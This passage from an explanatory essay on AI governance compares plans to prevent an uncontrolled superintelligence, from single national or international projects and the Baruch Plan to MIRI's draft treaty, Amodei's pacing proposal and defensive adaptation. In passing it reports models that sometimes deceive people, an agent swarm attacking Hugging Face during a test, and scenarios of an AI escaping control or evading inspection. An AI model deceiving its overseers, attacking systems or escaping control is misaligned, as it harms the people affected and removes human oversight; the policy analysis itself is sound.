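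An attack without legal authority would also give the target the right to defend itself and to ask its allies for help, making a wider war more likely. A private company would have even less legal protection. The UN Charter does not bind it directly, but it would break criminal laws against hacking and destroying property, and its government could be held responsible if it had directed the attack.

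In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed that governments agree to limit AI training and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted them to announce this in advance so that no country would misjudge what they would do. His plan leaves the decision to governments instead of a laboratory, and partly answers the complaint about consent. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. Members could accept inspections and shutdowns on their own territory, while a strike on a non-member state would still need Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

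An act can be illegal and still be morally right. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's authorisation, and an independent commission later judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. But NATO was responding to violence that had already begun, and its 19 member governments had agreed to the campaign. A project that attacked its rivals on its own authority, because of what they might build, would have neither justification.

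## Would a single government or international project be better?

A government could merge the AI companies on its territory into one project, and a group of governments could do the same across many countries. Such a project would have more authority than a private laboratory and more power to enforce its decisions, but it would still have to deal with countries that refused to join.

### American calls for a national project

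In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, published 32 recommendations. The news site MeriTalk reported that the first was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission used "AGI" to mean a system that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field and outperforms the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

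The wartime Manhattan Project put nearly all American work on the bomb under one general. The Commission only asked Congress to give long-term contracts to existing AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which could have kept competing. It recommended no safety measures for AGI. Its advice was not binding, and Congress has not set up the programme.

President Donald Trump made the same comparison in November 2025, when he signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. He told the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as materials, biotechnology and nuclear energy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to help. The order does not make AGI the goal or require anyone to stop building it.

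The leading American laboratories were still separate, competing companies in December 2026. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that the Trump administration wants to remove regulations that it thinks could make America lose its lead. They see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, so an American crash programme intended to win such a race might provoke it.

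### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar asked what would change if one project did all the West's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Under their definition, several developers that each need a government licence still count as several projects.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think ending the race would help less than it seems to, because regulation could slow separate companies down too. Competitors also have some reason to expose one another's mistakes and to sell safer systems.

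The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips would speed up the project, and a longer lead would give it more time to stop and check its system. But the project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

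One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post thought a merger would slow progress enormously, and considered this the most important point because it would leave more time for alignment research. The reader's example was nuclear fusion, where governments put most of their money into a few very large reactors and progress became very slow. Another commenter replied that the lack of better magnets and materials had mainly held fusion back. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how a merger affects speed, because there was hardly any earlier Western work for it to absorb.

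A single project would have fewer systems to protect from thieves and could use the government's best defences, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. A critic illustrated the case for merging with invented figures. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three projects, they have to divide their efforts, and their chance with each falls to 33%. The chance that they steal from at least one of the three is 70% (1 − 0.67^3). The three would be as safe together as the single project only if each cut its risk to about 21%. Hadshar and Davidson expected that the government could protect several projects well enough.

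Davidson and Hadshar worry most about the concentration of power. A merger would remove the protection against coups that competitors provide. It would also leave the project with no commercial pressure to sell its best systems and with very close ties to one president. The government could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid it to lobby, but a government can repeal such rules, whereas competing companies have to sell to survive. They had seen no convincing plan to stop a project from ignoring the rules once it became very powerful.

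They concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but called the question very unclear. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts that risk at 50% might accept much more concentrated power to reduce it.

They also denied that one project will inevitably absorb the others. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support two projects. A government could also require the leading project to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If effective computing power grows 13-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, this would limit the lead to about 11 months. American companies are already less than 11 months apart, so the rule would matter only if one of them gained a larger lead.

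The most serious published disagreement is a version of the earlier argument about repeated risk, that every extra project adds another chance of disaster. A reader argued that because destroying is easier than protecting, an aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one might not help much. The reader concluded that the world should build as few of these AIs as possible, inspect each one carefully, and use the safe ones for alignment research before building more. Davidson and Hadshar answered that a single good project might prevent disaster at the others by publishing a way to align AI or by producing solid evidence that ordinary training produces dangerous systems.

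Suppose that each project independently has a 40% chance of solving alignment:

| Number of projects | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Five projects are much better than one if a single success is enough to protect everybody, but they are almost certain to end in disaster if a single failure is enough to ruin everybody. In the discussion, one of the two authors thought that a good project could rescue the others at the capability levels of the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman. That author later judged that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. The single-project plan is about superintelligence, where the critic's side of the argument is stronger.

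### The Manhattan trap

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to have it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that racing would be extremely dangerous.

As in MAIM, rivals such as Russia and China would have a strong reason to stop the American project before it finished. They might hold back if they did not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. They might hold back if they did not know how far the project had got, but huge data centres are hard to hide. They might also hold back if they thought they could win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time for safety. Spying might make an attack less likely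 by helping rivals keep up, but the United States would then be paying for its rivals' research.

The same assumptions make it more likely that the project will lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave developers little time to work out how to control each new system. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to stage a coup and end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

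Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, which is the same game as the stag hunt described earlier. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so the state should hold back if

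10q > 1 + q

This is true whenever *q* is above about 11%, which even rather unreliable inspections might achieve. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value is 8 instead of 2, *q* has to be above 33%, and if it is 9.5, above 67%. If it is more than 10, the state will race even when it is certain that its rival will not.

The argument therefore applies only to governments that think winning is dangerous. A president who felt sure of controlling a superintelligence might much prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. Even a cautious government may race if it distrusts its rival. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own project will threaten human survival, but a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence if the United States stops. A government that cared only about its own survival would continue.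 It would stop if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

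Someone who wants to come first in order to stop reckless projects, as Yudkowsky did, has a different motive from someone who wants to beat China. But other states couldn't easily tell the difference, and they would have the same reason to attack in either case.

### Designs for an international project

An international project could include the main rival. Davidson and Hadshar thought the case for merging American projects with Chinese ones was probably stronger than the case for merging American projects with each other, because the American government can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both countries. They also thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to a merger.

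Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to build advanced AI. It would be one of the most secure places on Earth, cut off from the internet and perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and make them provably safe before moving on to more capable ones. People elsewhere could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical images.

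Members would forbid any outside training run that used more than about 10^24 computing operations. They would also stop exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not sign. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the United States and a few other countries to begin with national bans and then invite everyone else. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, promises democratic oversight by the whole world. But Hausenloy and colleagues gave no voting rule, and they deliberately did not address how to get governments to agree or how to enforce the ban.

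In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published a much more detailed plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares.

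The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other founders would own 15% between them. Countries that obey the rules would get 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the US government could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision, so China could not block one they all supported even if it bought every share for sale.

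Forethought prefers fixed voting shares to one vote per person because AGI might allow a country to gain a majority of votes by increasing its population very quickly, for instance by creating digital citizens.

Under MacAskill's plan, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could switch off all the data centres. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse this. Alternatively, each founding country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. He thinks the United States might join because it needs its allies' chipmaking equipment and researchers, which they could threaten to withhold. He has since become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks commercial incentives may be enough to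 solve alignment.

He based the plan on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in 1964. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used international telephone lines, which gave the United States about 60%. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the United States needed support from at least some European countries. The network reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Under the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, the United States accepted a limit of 40% of the votes.

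Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share control of a valuable technology if it wants its allies' support. It is a weaker guide to how countries could share a dangerous technology. Intelsat's members had free access to all its inventions and technical data, but an AI consortium could hardly give every member the weights of its best model. Forethought therefore suggests full access for a few founders and less for countries that join later. Intelsat also never had to stop its competitors. The Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971 without harming Intelsat, but a competitor that built an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone.

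### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed placing atomic energy under one international body. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and a board of experts under David Lilienthal designed an authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory.

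President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to a new United Nations commission on 14 June. Baruch made it stricter. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and only the authority could research atomic explosives, which would help it recognise secret bomb projects. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once adequate controls were in place. Like MAGIC, the plan would have given one body a monopoly on the dangerous work.

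Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and then work out how to check that nobody was making more. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then kept it from going any further.

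Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have sent foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union while the Americans still had their bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Soviet leaders also expected most of the authority's members to side with the United States, so the veto was their main protection. The United States made agreement harder by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb project in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that would have stopped it.

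An AI project that included China could fail for similar reasons. If China stopped its largest training runs on the first day, it would be trusting a project in which the Americans had a majority of the votes and the most advanced models. If the Americans handed over their weights first, China could copy them and leave. Katzke and Futerman may be right that both countries would be better off holding back, but they would still have to get through a period in which one of them could cheat.

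An agreement would be easier in some ways than in 1946. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so an early agreement would not require anyone to give one up. The leader also has more reason to want controls, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its own builders. The American bomb posed little danger to Americans as long as nobody else had one. But inspection could be harder, since producing bomb material takes mines and large plants, while a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks.

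### Countries that stay outside

The designs differ most in what they offer or threaten to do to countries outside the project:

| Design | Who votes | Who holds the dangerous material | How members deal with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Member states, with no veto on punishments | The international authority | Punish violators, by force if necessary |
| MAGIC (2023) | Not specified | One isolated facility | Stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment |
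| Forethought's Intelsat model (2025) | Member states, with weighted votes | Possibly a few founders | Not specified |
| MacAskill's draft treaty (2026) | Member states, in proportion to their shares | Nine founders, each with an encrypted part | Share profits with those that obey the rules and end AI trade with the rest |

Export controls work best against countries that cannot make their own chips, and China already makes some. The controls also have to get stricter as algorithms improve. MacAskill would let outsiders train models with up to 10^27 operations without permission, a thousand times MAGIC's limit of 10^24. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^27 operations today will need only 10^24 in a little over six years.

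Paying outsiders to stop may work better with small countries than with large ones. MacAskill would divide half of the 10% reserved for obedient countries equally and the other half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get around 0.9% of the project if nearly every country qualified. It could also buy access to some of the models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. But the project might soon be strong enough to break that promise without consequences. Forethought warns that outsiders who expect such a project to become a world government may steal its weights, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres.

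If trade restrictions and payments fail, members have to tolerate the outsider's project or attack it. Abolishing the veto, as Baruch wanted, would remove a legal obstacle to an attack but would not make attacking a nuclear power safer.

Making China a founder would bring in the most important outsider, but it would also give China part of the weights and a switch for the data centres, which the United States would be reluctant to accept. Either country could still run its own secret project and use what its scientists had learned in the shared one. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post doubted that governments would put more effort into the shared project than into the secret ones. A treaty that banned building a superintelligence would avoid the quarrel over who controls the project, but its members would still need a way to stop countries that refused to sign.

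## What other ways are there to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence?

Governments could ban superintelligence, let several projects continue under shared limits, or accept that the technology will spread and prepare for it, all without putting one project in charge. Anyone proposing such a plan still has to explain whom the rules bind, who checks compliance, and what happens to developers who break the rules.

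### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from MIRI, which by 2024 preferred worldwide coordination to a pivotal act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form the coalition's first executive council, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. Every member would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. The ban would have no end date, but members might lift it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed on methods that work, which could take decades.

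Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training one. They chose to limit the number of computing operations instead:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

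By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit of 10^24 operations, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors to registered sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

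Better algorithms would soon make these limits useless. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and somebody could train it in a week on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training general-purpose AI much more efficient, and research on more efficient AI chips. They would also ban work on training models across many scattered sites, because a hundred hidden sets of 16 chips, costing about $50 million in total, could perform 10^24 operations in a week if they could work together efficiently. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

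They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. The treaty therefore has to cover countries that never sign it. Members would normally begin with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The draft justifies such attacks as pre-emptive self-defence, though that would be hard to claim against a project still months from completion. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

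Enforcement is weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, would need the whole council's agreement, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own spies, and could act against the other on evidence it considered credible. In a serious dispute, the treaty would depend on the same threats of sabotage and war as mutual assured AI malfunction.

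### The campaign for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and helped propose MAGIC in 2023, made a shorter case for a ban in *Persuasion* in June 2026. He thinks that no known technique would let people control AIs vastly more capable than themselves, and that even if one scientist found such a technique, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then organise an international agreement. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside it. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning.

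Miotti answers the objection that such cooperation is unrealistic by comparing it to nuclear nonproliferation. He writes that people doubted that too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the nonproliferation treaty, and North Korea after leaving it. The world has survived those failures, but it might not be able to recover from a single uncontrolled superintelligence.

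Countries could also act without waiting for a treaty. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI systems before companies build or release them, halt recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and make executives criminally liable for serious harm. Under this proposal, countries would also close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. This would pressure any developer that needs customers abroad, but it would have little effect on a secret government project.

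### What inspectors can and cannot detect

Large data centres are the easiest part of a project to find. Miotti notes that they can use as much power as a small city, and that the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because nearly all the most advanced ones come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

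Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can make forbidden training difficult by requiring slow connections between them. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow cables could answer customers' questions but not train a large new model. Remote monitoring is less dependable. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass the security of current chips, so inspectors would have to stay on site, or the chips would have to remain off until better monitoring was ready.

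It is harder to find chips that companies sold years ago, or to see inside a military base. Research can be even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and a handful of them could develop a new approach on ordinary computers. For such cases, the draft relies partly on whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum.

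Inspectors would find it hardest to tell what people are using existing models for. A data centre that seems to be serving customers might be running thousands of automated AI researchers. In August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for this to matter much, so Scher and colleagues concentrated on training. By late 2026, METR's study of Anthropic suggested that models were already speeding up AI research, so a treaty signed now would probably have to cover the use of models as well as their training. Scher and colleagues had warned that such monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

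An effective ban would remove the race to be first and the winner's power over everyone else. It would protect people even if nobody had solved the control problem. But its members would still have to find and stop every serious attempt, just as a single project would. They would have more authority than a single project and could monitor from more places, but they would have no superintelligence to help them.

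### Amodei's plan to slow several projects

Amodei wants several companies to continue developing AI, but more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons in September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

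He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can act on their own and sometimes deceive people, so he expects an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that this might include a global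 speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express), so he is seeking cooperation from a rival whose progress he is trying to limit.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a new frontier model could help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic's wait would exempt safety research, and the proposed law would let a government agency extend the waiting period.

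Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model, and each model halves the time needed for the next. The company would have to wait after each of the first four models before starting the next one.

| Waiting period | Time to build five models |
|---|---|
| None | 233 days |
| 14 days | 289 days |
| 60 days | 473 days |
| 90 days | 593 days |

Without a wait between models, the later ones arrive almost at once, while a 60-day wait limits the company to about six a year, however fast its AI works. The real delay would be shorter than the wait, since people and older models could continue the research in the meantime. But if only American companies had to wait, three 90-day waits could set them back by more than their average seven-month lead over Chinese developers.

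Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He thinks it would be impossible to arrange, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

OpenAI also favours many projects, and on 30 November 2026 it rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". It proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and society could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

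OpenAI suggested perplexity as the main measure of capability, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came in position *i*, its perplexity over *N* words is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has begun to publish its own progress.

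Perplexity would be hard to use as a legal limit. The result depends on which text the testers choose and how each model divides it into pieces, and a developer can improve a model's score by training it on similar text. A model can also become much better at long tasks without becoming much better at predicting words. The score also doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, since language models already predict text better than people do.

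OpenAI's proposed standards give no figure for any threshold and name nobody to enforce one. OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were following similar standards. That is a good argument for common rules, but OpenAI stated no penalty for a company that ignored its proposal.

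### Objections to pacing

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, supports much of Amodei's proposed legislation but doubts it would be strict enough. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that met the letter of the law. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for a California law and kept another for its own decisions. The major companies already test their models, so a legal duty to test adds little unless somebody can act on a bad result. He also says evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

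Mowshowitz also finds no real argument in Amodei's essay that companies can build superintelligence safely. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, his main objection to a pause is practical, and better inspections might address it. If he wouldn't, he is accepting the risk for the benefits, and other people may disagree with that choice.

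Others distrust the companies' motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that established companies would write the rules to keep out newcomers, and that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could stop AI development. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. Le Pogam's point about officials is more serious, because an agency that decides how long each company must wait could favour one over another. The agency would still have less power than a single project, because it could delay a superintelligence but would not own one.

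With pacing, companies would not have to defeat one another, and each would have more time for safety. But several projects could still reach superintelligence, each with its own chance of losing control. Governments would also have to make reluctant companies comply. At home they can use fines, licences and lawsuits, though a lawsuit is no use after an irreversible disaster. Against a foreign government's project, they would again have to rely on persuasion, trade restrictions or force.

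### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Both announced another exchange by or in November. That month, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the work had begun and that he expected the countries to exchange ideas on testing advanced models before release.

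Neither government agreed to limit its AI development. Even the incident channel needs more work, as the analyst Paul Triolo explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones are serious enough to share. The channel might still prevent a war, for instance if an escaped American AI damaged a Chinese hospital and China would otherwise assume the attack was deliberate.

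On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary and has no legal force.

Britain wants a wider agreement among the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he hoped G20 leaders would sign a "Manchester Compact" on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four aims: keeping AI under human control, making developers disclose risks and incidents, letting independent experts assess them, and ensuring that the public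 benefits. AISI is to propose technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI told Burnham there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The compact may turn out to be another set of promises. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) found that G20 countries had discussed AI cooperatively for years, but the principles they adopted in 2019 were not binding. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has dismissed international guardrails. Burnham said the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

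| Plan or agreement | Whom it binds | Who checks | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Members, who may also act against non-members | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack |
| Miotti's proposed ban | Members | Members, mainly by watching chips and data centres | Export controls and sanctions |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier companies under American law | Embedded evaluators, auditors and a government agency | Legal action |
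| OpenAI's proposed standards | Companies that accept them | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House accord | Nobody legally | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | No limits on development | Each government reports incidents | No penalty announced |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | G20 countries that sign | Independent experts | Not specified |

So far, governments and companies have accepted only the measures that demand the least of them. Only MIRI's draft proposes a response to a nuclear-armed country that keeps building after sanctions fail, and that response could start a war.

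### Accepting the spread and building defences

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that trying to stop the spread of AI is the wrong way to prevent misuse. Because any AI capability becomes cheaper every year, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to contain it. She recommended using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its arrival in models that almost anyone can use. For example, software companies could use that time to find and fix flaws, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could learn to recognise dangerous orders.

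This plan restricts hardly any AI developers and does not require anyone to find every project. It assumes that some people will misuse AI, and is meant to make their attacks fail or do little damage. It could also work without international agreement, since a country that improves its own defences is safer whatever its rivals do.

Leading models can help defenders use the buffer. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that Anthropic's six-week delay had helped it move staff to security work and find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But the buffer may be too short for other organizations. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier on average. If a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable software, it will be exposed for eight months after open-weight models catch up. British officials received more reports of AI-assisted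 attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though they did not say how many succeeded.

Defence also depends on the least careful participant. Suppose 50 suppliers sell a dangerous DNA sequence, and each independently has a 98% chance of screening orders properly. The chance that all 50 do so is about 36%, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Governments would have to make suppliers comply and stop imports from countries that refused. They would therefore have to police many other businesses under a plan meant to avoid policing AI developers.

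A superintelligence would be much harder to resist than a criminal with a good hacking program. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, perhaps a biological weapon or an unfamiliar method of manipulation. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. Amodei is more hopeful and thinks well-directed AI will be among the best protections against careless or malicious AI. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage, as the disagreement between Herd and his readers showed.

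Toner's buffer is most useful when a careful developer discovers a capability before a dangerous developer gets it. If the first superintelligence escapes from the leading project, there is no buffer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, one of the leading companies. Defenders might instead use a controlled superintelligence to stop the uncontrolled one, but to respond in time it would need access to much of the world's infrastructure and permission to act without waiting for human approval. Whoever controlled it could then have nearly as much power as the winner of the race.

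Slower development would give defenders more time. A waiting period would delay when each capability first appears, and a limit on training or on publishing model weights would also delay its spread. With an extra year, a country might secure its hospitals and power stations against known kinds of attack. But if a superintelligence could invent an attack that nobody had prepared for, people would still have to prevent anyone from building an uncontrolled superintelligence.
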